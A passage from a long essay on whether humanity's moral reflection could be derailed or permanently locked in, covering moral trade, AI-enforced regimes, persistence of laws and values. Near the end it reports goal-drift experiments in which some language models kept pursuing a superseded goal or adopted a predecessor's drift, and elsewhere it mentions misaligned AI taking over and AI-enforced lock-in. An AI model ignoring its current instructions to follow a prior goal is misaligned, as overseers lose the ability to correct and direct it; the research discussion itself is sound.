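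Their other argument is that, on some moral views, twice the resources can always support twice the value. An ideal society confined to our galaxy would then achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. To achieve most of what is possible, a society would also have to use the available resources in almost exactly the best way, because the best uses are probably far better than nearly all the others.

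Anyone who finds this fanatical can hold that value has an upper limit, but many views with a limit are demanding in another way. If good and bad things count separately, each up to its own limit, one star system's worth of bad among 10²² stars could halve the total. The authors find only a narrow group of views forgiving, mainly ones that subtract the bad from the good before applying a limit low enough for humanity to approach. These views also have a strange result. If vast amounts of good and bad exactly cancel out, adding one happy solar system could turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one.

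Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. It implies that a 60 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, can be better than a guaranteed wonderful one, although they don't say that anyone ought to take the gamble. They also give an example of how much depends on the way people handle moral uncertainty, in which the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on one view and 0.8 on two others. Weighting the three views equally gives an average of about 0.53. They doubt this method because it gives views without an upper limit on value less weight whenever astronomers discover that the universe is bigger, but they have no agreed method to replace it.

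Given this uncertainty, the commenter with the large number would not pursue any set of values to its limit. Humanity could begin with changes that almost nobody considers wrong, such as ending poverty and reversing climate change. This would protect well against the worst mistakes, but if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, a world that stopped there would miss nearly all the value it could have had.

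### Whether people would converge on the good

People are more likely to hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but many aeroplanes exist because engineers set out to build them. Forethought asks whether humanity would aim at the good in the same way.

For deliberation to succeed, most people with power would have to reach an accurate moral view. They would also need to want what is best, whatever it turns out to be. A woman who gives to the poor only because she cares about the poor doesn't meet this condition. She would have to be willing to give to something else if she learned that it mattered more. Finally, people would have to be able to act on what they had learned, without being stopped by obstacles such as competition that no one controls, false ideas too catchy to escape, or institutions that became permanent too early.

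Past moral progress is weak evidence that all this will happen. People tend to approve of the changes that produced their own values, whatever those changes were. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Many past victims of injustice also campaigned for themselves, which chickens can't do and digital minds designed never to complain wouldn't do.

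Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and faulty reasoning, but people might not ask them open questions. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Someone who did ask an open question might not be moved by the answer, even if a million years of thought would have convinced her. Forethought compares giving her that answer to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

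Wealth might help, since even people who care only slightly about others could give away most of a vast fortune once they had everything they wanted for themselves. But billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn at a 5 per cent return. Some selfish wants also have no natural limit, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival.

The main argument against convergence applies whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, the correct morality may strike most people as alien. Some philosophers think that nobody can sincerely accept a moral claim without being moved by it. In that case, people may avoid learning moral truths that would require too much sacrifice. Others think this is possible, so people might learn the truth and behave as before.

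If moral realism is false, there may be nothing beyond people's own starting points to make them agree. Two people might both become utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of mind produces them most efficiently. If they have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each of 20 such questions, and the questions are independent, their chance of agreeing on all 20 is about 12 per cent. On a sufficiently demanding view, a single disagreement is enough to lose most of the value.

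The critic of the essays objects that they assume people would discover moral truths, if there are any, through reflection. Perhaps people instead perceive such truths through a moral sense that argument doesn't improve and that AI systems lack. The objection is fair, and if people do have such a sense, more debate and better advisers might do little good, while anything that dulled it, including dependence on AI, could be disastrous.

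### How moral trade could help

People who never agree about what is good can still trade. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob most about litter, he can start recycling if she promises to stop littering, and both will think the world has improved. Such trades could be worth far more in space. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority want as many happy beings as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other 20 billion galaxies to the minority, which would give each group nearly everything it wanted.

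Forethought considers this the most promising route to a future with most of the possible value. It could work even if only a small minority of people, perhaps as few as one in a million, found the right view and cared about acting on it. MacAskill first put the future's expected value at less than 1 per cent of its potential, then raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent after encountering some such arguments. After further study, he put it at 5 to 10 per cent, the estimate Dai responded to.

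But some moral views leave little to trade. If two groups both want every galaxy, and each considers the other's use of it worthless, a group with 1 per cent of the resources may get little more than 1 per cent of what it wants. Trade can be hardest between groups with similar views. For example, two religions that each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Sometimes a mixed solution exists. Creating minds that are both blissful and wise, for instance, could satisfy people who care only about bliss and people who care only about wisdom.

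Bargaining also allows threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture animals unless he hands over his resources. Giving in leaves him worse off, and refusing may be worse still. On views that give suffering extra weight, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the good in the future. If a small group rules, it might include nobody who holds the right values and would bargain for them. Majorities can also ban what minorities value most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares such bans to current laws against MDMA and psychedelics, which a hedonist might see as a ban on the best goods money can buy.

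The critic thinks trade matters only in a rather special case, where some people have the right values, most don't, and those who do have significant power. But they need less power than this suggests. In the bargain over galaxies, a small group could do very well because the majority wanted so little of what the group wanted. The critic is right, though, about a world whose rulers all have unlimited ambitions, and Forethought itself expects advanced technology and great wealth to make such ambitions more common.

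Pessimism about convergence could also make competition worse. Someone convinced that nobody else will ever share her values might conclude that she should seek as much power as possible. Forethought replies that if she started with a billionth of the world's power and increased it a hundredfold, she would still control almost nothing. She could probably do more good by assuming that people can converge and helping them do so. This reply is much less persuasive for a head of state or the head of a leading AI company, who starts with far more than a billionth.

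### How the answers change the share of value lost

Bad deliberation may account for much or little of the shortfall in MacAskill's estimate, depending on what better deliberation could achieve. Suppose humanity is heading for 10 per cent of the best feasible value. If it could reach 30 per cent by deliberating as well as possible, it loses two thirds of what it could have had through bad deliberation. If it could reach only 12 per cent, it loses one sixth. MacAskill's figure is therefore compatible with either Dai's estimate of more than half or Christiano's of about a fifth.

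The loss from derailed deliberation is largest if good deliberation would find moral truths that people would act on, and if only a few possible futures are nearly as good as the best one. The loss is smaller if people would learn the truth and ignore it, since better deliberation would then change little.

If there are no moral truths, how much is lost when deliberation goes wrong depends on whose ideal reflection sets the standard. If many outcomes are acceptable, most honest deliberation will reach one of them and little is at stake. If each person's ideal is narrow and different from everyone else's, the future will probably disappoint nearly everyone, but better deliberation alone could do little about it. If the chosen process is the only standard, the loss comes entirely from interference, factual mistakes and broken rules, but it could still be large if AI systems make manipulation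 easy.

Successful trade generally reduces the loss, because a minority that thinks well can secure much of what matters even if the majority thinks badly. The minority can't do this if bad thinking leads the majority to forbid the trade or let a few people take all the power. The loss would then depend on how long the prohibition or the rulers lasted.

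## Whether an error could become permanent

The harm a mistake does to humanity depends on how long the mistake lasts. Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies unchanged forever, and none succeeded. Anyone who fears a permanent error has to explain what stopped these rulers and why the same things might not stop someone in the future.

### Why regimes and creeds have changed

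In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman identify death as one cause of change, since a ruler's successor may want something else. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom they cite, thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It may matter less elsewhere. An analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most lose power in some other way first.

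People also die and are replaced by new generations, and parents never pass on their views exactly. Writing preserves some of those views, but far less than a mind contains. For example, people can still read the Bible, but they can't ask its writers about embryo research.

Rulers have also needed other people to obey them. A coup succeeds when the soldiers join it or stay in their barracks, and a rebellion sometimes wins even against loyal troops. Regimes that are safe at home may still fall to foreigners. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire had lasted about a century when the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. Foreigners can also unsettle a society without invading it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in other countries were so obviously richer and happier.

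New technology can change which values succeed. Farming brought larger groups together and favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, adds two more causes of change. He notes that governments have never been able to monitor or control most of what happens in their countries, and that most of today's governments don't want to freeze society, because they hope to improve their citizens' lives.

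### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have a real chance. Suppose ten moral outlooks each have a one in ten chance of governing the distant future, and a war leaves only two of them with any chance. The war was a lock-in event, even though nobody knows yet which of the two will prevail. Human extinction would also be a lock-in event.

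They are especially concerned about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Lock-in would concern them even if it weren't permanent, provided it lasted for millions of years and greatly affected how good the future is.

In *The Precipice*, Ord instead defines lock-in as making key aspects of a civilisation's future almost impossible to change. This definition fits badly with people who could change their society but never will, like the citizens who never want to reform their court. A definition based on probability covers them. As its authors admit, however, it also covers a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has considered the matter so well that it is unlikely to change its mind. Lock-in is therefore broader than derailment, and showing that lock-in is likely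 doesn't show that humanity will lock in a mistake.

### How AI could remove the causes of change

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could overcome each of these obstacles. They assume the AGI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

The founders of a regime could store their values in a mind instead of a book. The mind might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI system that had spent years discussing difficult cases with them. Unlike a book, it could rule on situations the founders never imagined.

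Digital storage can also prevent copying errors. The simplest method is to keep several copies and repair any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong each year, independently of the others. With 11 copies and a repair every year, the chance that a majority goes wrong in the same year at any point in a million years is about one in 2,300. With 21 copies it is about 3 in 100 billion. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the regime would have to keep them in different places.

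The founders would also need an institution that acts on these values. If AI systems did all its essential work, including that of police and soldiers, and shared the institution's goals, nobody inside it would want to stage a coup. MacAskill gives the example of a constitution that an AGI enforces. Instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret their constitution, Americans could in effect ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant.

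Those systems would have to keep learning about the world, and what they learned might change their goals. To guard against this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind whenever a hard case came up, tell it only what it needed to know and ask for a ruling. For an important decision, it could start many copies, give them the arguments in different orders and have them discuss their answers. It could reset other systems to a tested state after each task, under supervisors that had learned less and so had less opportunity to drift. Some of this would be cruel if the systems had feelings, but that might not deter an unscrupulous regime.

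A regime that still feared drift could keep its systems away from any argument that unsettled them, or ban philosophy altogether. Even incoherent values might last if the regime prevented anyone from examining them. This is particularly worrying for deliberation because a society could keep a false belief indefinitely without answering the objections to it. Finnveden and colleagues also consider that all sufficiently thoughtful institutions might end up acting in much the same way, perhaps because moral realism is true, in which case only institutions that refused to think could stay fixed on other values.

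Disasters and enemies could still destroy the institution. Ord puts natural existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 a century, and at that rate humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. But AI systems don't catch diseases, and with nuclear power or stored fuel they could survive the years of darkness after an asteroid strike or a huge volcanic eruption.

To deal with enemies, the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving to found one in space. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that this would require watching everyone constantly, but think constant surveillance would be affordable if needed. In 2022, renting about as much computing power as a human brain has cost around $10 an hour, and prices had fallen by a factor of somewhere between 6 and 300 each decade. Even at the slowest rate, the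 same power would cost about 28 cents an hour after 20 years.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument is about what would be feasible if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create such an institution. It also assumes that people can align AI systems with a chosen goal. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier alignment problem than AI developers do today. Its systems would need only human-level ability, and it could use slow, expensive safety methods because it could forbid less careful rivals. If nobody solves alignment in time, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to rule the world.

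They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less sure that an AI system's goals would stay the same, because they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are most confident that a society could last millions of years on Earth, since it could give up growth and invention entirely. To last for trillions of years, a society would have to travel through space and might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could last that long.

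They don't claim that anyone will build such an institution. Perhaps few people would want one they could not later change. They also don't claim that stability would necessarily take much effort. Values might settle on their own once people stop ageing, there is little left to invent and AI systems can pursue any goal equally well.

The same methods could also protect deliberation. An institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. It might permanently ban weapons that could destroy civilisation and leave every other question open. A long reflection would probably need something like this, and its founders would have to decide correctly which questions to close.

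### From possible to likely

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have lasting effects on how good the future is. He is responding to people who think the effects of our actions, except for extinction, will eventually fade. He calls an effect "persistent path-dependence" if it could easily not have occurred had history gone differently, should last on average for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how good we expect even the distant future to be. He treats lock-in as a large and predictable amount of persistent path-dependence.

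He also doubts that extinction is such a special case. He thinks it more likely than not that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Preventing human extinction therefore mainly affects which civilisation will live here. AI systems that took over would probably also build a civilisation. Anyone who thinks it would be worse than ours is already comparing how good civilisations would be in the far future, and has no obvious reason to refuse to compare different human ones.

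Several of the mechanisms MacAskill describes would affect deliberation directly. For example, people may become able to choose what their successors believe. Most future minds will probably be AI systems, whose designers can choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually progresses because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work in the same way. If so, a generation that designed its successors to agree with it would stop moral progress, even if it meant well. A dictator could also design subjects who sincerely approved of him, so he would not need to watch them.

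People may also learn to edit their own minds. A zealot could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence would ever change his mind. He could give himself a desire to obey his teacher and a second desire never to lose the first. Ordinary people might do the same under pressure. A community that hates some opinion might expect its members to make themselves incapable of holding it. Christiano's restrictions on binding commitments would have to cover the changes people make to their own minds as well as the instructions they give their AI systems.

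A world government, or a single country that dominated all the others, would not face the outside pressure that has changed many regimes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, describes how a world government might arise for good reasons, if the major powers agreed to stronger global governance to manage explosive technological progress and avoid racing one another. With no rivals and with AI to enforce it, the resulting constitution could last for an extremely long time. If a dictator ruled the world instead, he would never have to defend his moral views to anyone who disagreed.

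### Ten years of power, then twenty

A regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines world government leaders who can make it very likely that they stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and use the 20 to secure another 40. If they can keep doing this, they have reached what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with a rocket fast enough never to fall back to Earth. The point of no return might therefore come long before anyone knows how to build a regime that lasts a million years.

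The leaders would have to keep reducing their risk of falling as well as lengthening their terms. If they have a 95 per cent chance of surviving each term, they have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten terms, or 10,230 years, but they will certainly fall eventually. If their chance of falling is instead 10 per cent in the first term and halves with each term after that, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

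MacAskill thinks people in power would have strong motives to try to make their rule permanent. Staying in power helps them protect whatever they value, and leaving the future open might seem reckless if fascists could take over later. Fascists would reason the same way about communists and democrats. Finnveden and colleagues add a more innocent motive. If AI greatly speeds up technological and political change, a single year may bring so much upheaval that people need far more stable institutions just to live out their lives safely. Once they have built those institutions, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

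Karnofsky points out that the cumulative chance of lock-in grows over time, because a society that rejects it this year may still choose it next year, while one that chooses it for even a few years may never get another choice. If the chance were a steady 0.1 per cent a year, it would add up to 63 per cent within 1,000 years and 99 per cent within 5,000. A society could avoid this only if the yearly chance kept falling, perhaps because it had built institutions to prevent lock-in.

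Overall, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance would fall by a third on average if there were a one in three chance that this century settles everything, or if outcomes were sure to narrow modestly, typically ending up about 18 per cent closer to the average.

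The figure of a third is a personal judgement, not derived from a model. It isn't a probability of derailment, because the variance would also fall if humanity settled on something good. It depends on his expectations about AI, including a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress, begins within ten years. He gives that estimate in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a short summary of the essay.

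### The trouble with rivals

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson complains that MacAskill confuses two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any departure from them. In the other, nobody takes over, but long competition in a stable world makes the fittest values the most common.

An authority set up to limit competition could itself become an immortal power. Hanson has a similar fear that a long reflection might never end, and he guesses that values would converge much faster under such an authority than under competition alone. MacAskill accepts that people must lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in.

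Hanson also denies that immortality would keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but programmers keep changing it, and old programs stop working. These examples are weaker than they seem. Nations change partly because their citizens die and their children disagree with them, and AI might remove this cause. Old software often fails because the machines and programs around it have changed. A regime that stopped all technological change could avoid this problem, but any rival that kept inventing would soon overtake it. So complete stagnation, the method Finnveden and colleagues trust most, is safe only for a regime without serious rivals.

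Much depends on whether one power could defeat the rest. Hanson thinks the only scenario that comes close is a single AI system quickly becoming more capable than all of humanity, and he is sceptical of it. Assadi suggests that a smaller advantage might be enough. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. A similar acceleration might take a country that starts at 15 per cent, roughly the position of China or the United States, to as much as 95 per cent. But Assadi notes that several countries might accelerate at nearly the same time, leaving the balance of power much the same. North Korea also shows that a poor country with nuclear weapons can be hard to coerce.

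Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, calls lock-in a weak point in his case and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could plausibly remove death, disorder and natural disasters as causes of change, but he is less sure about attacks from other societies. He suggests these might end if whoever first develops AI that automates science gains the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, if the major powers divide the galaxy between them and agree never to invade one another, or if settlements in space are easier to defend than to attack.

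Even if military competition continued, the future might not be open, because the winners could be digital minds much like Carlsmith's locusts. Karnofsky distinguishes this outcome from deliberate lock-in and from true dynamism, where the future stays unpredictable, perhaps because people have taken measures to prevent the other two. He thinks this century could still be the most important one if it determines which of the three happens. He would keep most of his argument even if lock-in proved impossible, because this could be humanity's last chance to shape the transition to a world run by something very unlike humans.

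Hanson also objects that no regime would be permanent, because aliens would challenge any ruler of Earth in roughly a billion years. But a billion years of cruelty would be a catastrophe on almost any view. The possibility of shorter regimes is a better reason for doubt. Assadi notes that a world government could last a million years and still rule for only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If the Earth has a billion habitable years left, that is a tenth of one per cent. For people who care about the whole future, even a tyranny that long would be only a setback if humanity recovered.

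### Whether a learning system can keep its values

Researchers have tested whether AI systems keep an assigned goal through a long task, though nobody can test whether a system would keep its values for a million years. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that all the systems it tested tended to drift from their goals when a long task required them to adapt and something pushed them towards a different goal.

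Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They asked each model to manage a fictional hedge fund's investments and maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urged it to reduce emissions instead. A model's drift score was 0 if it put all the money into stocks that served its goal and 1 if it put it all into stocks that worked against that goal. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while all the newer models scored at or very near 0.

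The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several adopted its drift. Some recognised the correct goal but did not fully pursue it, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the settings. In another test, the researchers replaced the model's instructions halfway through with instructions to pursue the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. In both tests, models often followed the pattern of what had already happened instead of their current instructions.

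This is a problem for the plan to check a regime's AI systems against an original copy. A fresh copy has to learn about the present from somebody, and if it reads records written by drifted systems, it may pick up their drift, as the newer models did. Finnveden and colleagues would have the institution brief several copies in different ways and compare their answers, which should remove random errors. But if one argument or distorted record misleads every copy in the same way, a majority vote won't correct the error.

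The experiments are weak evidence about the distant future. They used models from 2024 and 2025, gave them goals through instructions, and ran simulations of a few dozen steps. A regime that cared about stability could test its systems far more thoroughly, and the newer models were already much better at resisting direct pressure.

Slow drift in the values of a regime's AI systems wouldn't necessarily restore deliberation, because the regime might move from one error to another without anyone examining the reasons. To correct a mistake, the systems would have to change in response to good arguments, and the methods that prevent drift would block those changes too.

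### Lock-in without a world power

Some kinds of lock-in need a power that no outsider can challenge, because they involve imposing one constitution on everybody, banning philosophy or invention worldwide, or stopping dissenters from settling other planets. A few strong states could achieve something similar through treaties enforced by AI systems. If defence became much easier than attack, each state could also lock in its own values without controlling the others. Humanity as a whole would then be permanently wrong only if nearly all of these states, or those with most of the resources, made serious mistakes.

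Other kinds of permanent error don't need a world government, only a great many people who won't reconsider. People could edit away their own doubts, design children who agree with them or tell their AI systems to ignore any later change of mind. An error might also become permanent without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn from the result, until a population settles on beliefs that may be false. The researchers reproduced this in simulations. They also found that the variety of ideas in real users' messages fell suddenly, and stayed lower, after the release of new GPT versions. That fits the hypothesis, but people can express a narrower range of ideas without believing anything false, and the range could widen again.

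Values might also come to change more slowly even if nobody tried to make them permanent. A commenter under MacAskill's summary argues that social change comes largely from technological, economic and demographic change, which will become much slower after a burst of AI-driven growth. But a society whose values changed at a hundredth of today's speed would still change as much in 10,000 years as ours does in a century. It would be locked in only if its values almost stopped changing or kept returning to the same state.

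Even if most people had made themselves unable to doubt, an open-minded minority could survive. In a world of ten billion, 1 per cent would be 100 million people. They might discover the mistake, but they couldn't persuade the others, so they would have to wait until open-minded people were the majority. In the past, this might have happened within a few generations as people died and others were born. It would never happen if the people who had given up doubting also lived indefinitely and designed most of the new people.

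## What history shows about lasting errors and recovery

Nobody can observe the far future, so any evidence about permanent errors has to come from errors people have already made. Christiano doubts that permanent backsliding is widespread, while Dai is alarmed by the backsliding he sees now. Both can be right, because a false belief that people will drop in 2200 looks the same today as one they will never drop. A belief's age doesn't show whether it is permanent either, since people accepted slavery for thousands of years before most people rejected it.

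The record also makes recovery look more reliable than it was, since it leaves out the errors that everyone still shares. Suppose people in 1700 held 40 seriously mistaken moral views, and their descendants have so far recognised and abandoned 20. A historian today who lists the errors of 1700 will include only those 20 and conclude that people always recover, although they have so far recovered from only half of their errors.

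Historians can learn more from past errors by asking how long each one lasted, what ended it, and whether the same cause would end a similar error in future. A tyranny that ended because the tyrant died is reassuring only if future tyrants will also die. An error that ended because its critics won the argument is more reassuring, provided that critics can still speak and be heard.

### Twenty recoveries in a row

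Suppose, purely as an illustration, that historians found 20 episodes in which a society's thinking went badly wrong, and that all 20 ended in recovery. Call the chance of recovery p, and start by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Twenty recoveries in a row are much more probable if p is high, so the record shifts belief towards high values. After n recoveries and no failures,

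chance that the next m episodes all end in recovery = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With n = 20 and m = 1, the probability of recovery is 21/22, so the chance that the next episode never ends is 1 in 22. With m = 20, the probability of recovering every time is 21/41, so the chance of at least one permanent failure in the next 20 episodes is 20/41, or about 49 per cent. Compounding a 1 in 22 risk 20 times would give 61 per cent, which is too high because each new recovery would be a further reason to expect the next.

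The estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. Someone who began with more confidence, as if she had already seen 80 other recoveries, would put the chance of a failure in the next 20 episodes at 20 in 121, or about 17 per cent. A failure in one country also wouldn't derail humanity if the rest of the world carried on.

But the calculation assumes that the next 20 episodes will be like the last 20, which is the point in dispute. A doctor whose last 20 pneumonia patients all recovered on antibiotics can't use that record to predict what will happen when the pharmacy runs out. After 1,000 such recoveries, the formula would give the next patient a 1 in 1,002 chance of dying, but a patient without antibiotics would be in as much danger as before.

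Sorting the episodes by what ended them is a partial remedy. Suppose 15 of the 20 ended when a ruler died or a foreign army won, and 5 ended because critics changed people's minds. In a future where rulers don't die and have no rivals, only those 5 count as evidence. The chance that the next episode never ends rises to 1 in 7, and the chance of at least one failure in the next 20 rises to about 77 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because argument might eventually have ended some of the other 15, but nobody can know because a death or a defeat ended them first.

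### Laws that outlast the interest in them

Laws provide better data than moral beliefs because researchers can look up when each one began and ended. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 state policies that American voters had accepted or rejected in referendums since 1900. Each vote fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50 per cent. A state where a measure won 50.5 per cent probably differs very little from one where it won 49.5, so if the policy's later history differs between them, the vote itself is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

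A hundred years after the vote, just under 80 per cent of the narrowly accepted policies were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of the narrowly rejected ones. A few thousand votes could therefore affect which laws people lived under after almost all the voters had died. Rejections were reversed nearly twice as often as acceptances, perhaps partly because supporters of a rejected policy try again. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) found that places where a land conservation measure narrowly failed later held about half a referendum more, on average, than places where one narrowly passed.

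Freitas-Groff thinks inattention best explains this persistence: people care about an issue during the campaign and then stop thinking about it. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds to fit the new law, or that policies built up their own support. Laws he judged important lasted about as long as the rest, so persistence wasn't limited to trivial ones. Measures that directly affected more people, or that newspapers had covered heavily before the vote, persisted less.

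So a mistake can last a century without anyone defending it. Dai mostly worries about people who are too sure of a bad idea to give it up, whereas these voters had largely forgotten there was anything to reconsider. Any laws that were mistakes were still only setbacks, because voters and legislators could repeal them, but someone had to think of doing so.

Most of the fading in these effects happens in the first few decades, and then it slows. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of a policy at about 50 years. If the gap between accepted and rejected policies kept halving at that rate, it would be 25 percentage points after a century, but it is about 40.

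A mixture of easy and stubborn mistakes would produce the same pattern. Suppose half of a society's mistakes each have a 5 per cent chance of being corrected each year, and the other half have a 0.1 per cent chance. In the first year, people correct about 2.6 per cent of their mistakes. A century later, nearly all the easy ones are gone, 90 per cent of the stubborn ones remain, and people correct only about 0.13 per cent of the remaining mistakes each year. Anyone who judged by the first few decades alone would be far too hopeful about the mistakes that were left.

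Freitas-Groff thinks winning a vote probably adds at least 100 years to a policy's time in force, on average. This surprised people who fund political campaigns, who had typically assumed that a win brought a policy forward by about five years. A commenter objected that a law can stay in force long after it has stopped making much difference. The effect is about a quarter smaller after a century for measures with more than 55 per cent support, since many of those would have passed eventually anyway. In the US Congress, bills that failed often came back later in a weaker form.

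### Hatred handed down for six centuries

Some economists have looked for much older traces. Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence* defines historical persistence as causal effects that work over a decade or more and help explain why places differ. One well-known study links medieval pogroms in German towns to Nazi violence in the same towns about 600 years later. Another links the slave trade to mistrust in Africa today. If townspeople can pass on a hatred of Jews for six centuries, other errors may also outlast the generation that made them.

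Much of the evidence for such long effects has turned out to be weaker than it looked, because neighbouring places resemble one another. If 100 villages in one valley share a dialect, a church and a way of farming, a researcher who counts them as 100 independent observations will be much too confident. Morgan Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, tested how much this matters by comparing sets of random numbers in which nearby places had similar values. Even a modest resemblance between neighbours made the results look several orders of magnitude more significant than they were.

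Kelly and the econometrician Timothy Conley later published a paper with the same title, *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024), in which they scattered 250 imaginary towns across a square and gave each two unrelated values, one "historical" and one "modern". A standard test should mistakenly find a link about 5 per cent of the time, but with no correction for the resemblance between neighbouring towns, it found one 38 per cent of the time. In 8 per cent of runs, the link was so strong that researchers would normally have treated it as beyond doubt.

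The two economists then reanalysed a leading result from each of 30 published persistence studies, with controls for geography. Most of the original studies had reported that chance alone would produce so strong a link at most about once in a thousand times. With the controls, only two results were significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and two more at 10 per cent. Even if none of the 30 effects were real, one or two would be expected to pass the 5 per cent test by luck. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly had applied simpler checks to 25 studies and found that the effects typically shrank by more than half.

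Conley and Kelly write that history's legacies may be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". A real effect can be impossible to detect when there are few independent places to compare.

Sevilla (2021), in *Persistence*, was somewhat more favourable to seven papers that MacAskill was considering citing in his book. He judged that together they provide moderate evidence of effects passed down through families, partly because of studies of immigrants' children. In the studies best able to separate cause from coincidence, a difference of one standard deviation in some historical event produced a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations in later outcomes. An effect of that size explains only about 1 per cent of the variation between places. Sevilla left open whether such effects usually fade, stay the same or grow, which is the most important question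 for anyone worried about permanence.

In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad defends "persistence skepticism", the view that most of our actions make no large and lasting difference to the far future. In his example, the long-run effects of an action follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation worth ten lives saved, so the chance of an effect worth more than 50 lives is below one in a million. Astronomically large effects are then so improbable that they hardly change the action's expected value. If most actions are like this, the effects of most mistakes should also fade until they no longer change the expected value of the future.

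The weakness of the persistence studies supports Thorstad less than it may seem to, because failing to detect an effect in poor data doesn't show that the effect has gone. He also allows for exceptions. In the 1990s the US Congress funded a search for dangerous asteroids, which has mapped about 95 per cent of those near Earth that are more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. Thorstad accepts that the search's long-run benefits may have exceeded those of any other use of the money, since the effects of extinction don't fade over time. The effects of a derailment wouldn't fade either. His argument gives good reason to doubt that any particular mistake will be permanent, but it can't show that none will be.

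### Whether countries are coming to agree

If wealth, education and contact with foreigners reliably corrected mistaken values, countries with more of all three should be moving towards the same values. In 2024, the behavioural scientists Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested whether values were converging, using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They chose 40 questions that appeared in all seven rounds and measured how far apart the national averages were on each.

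The averages moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The gap grew most on questions about tolerance and self-expression. The spread of views on whether homosexuality is justifiable increased by 141 per cent. The share of people in Australia who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 per cent when the survey first reached the country to 18 per cent in the latest round. In Pakistan, the share rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

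Wealth didn't have the same effect everywhere. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

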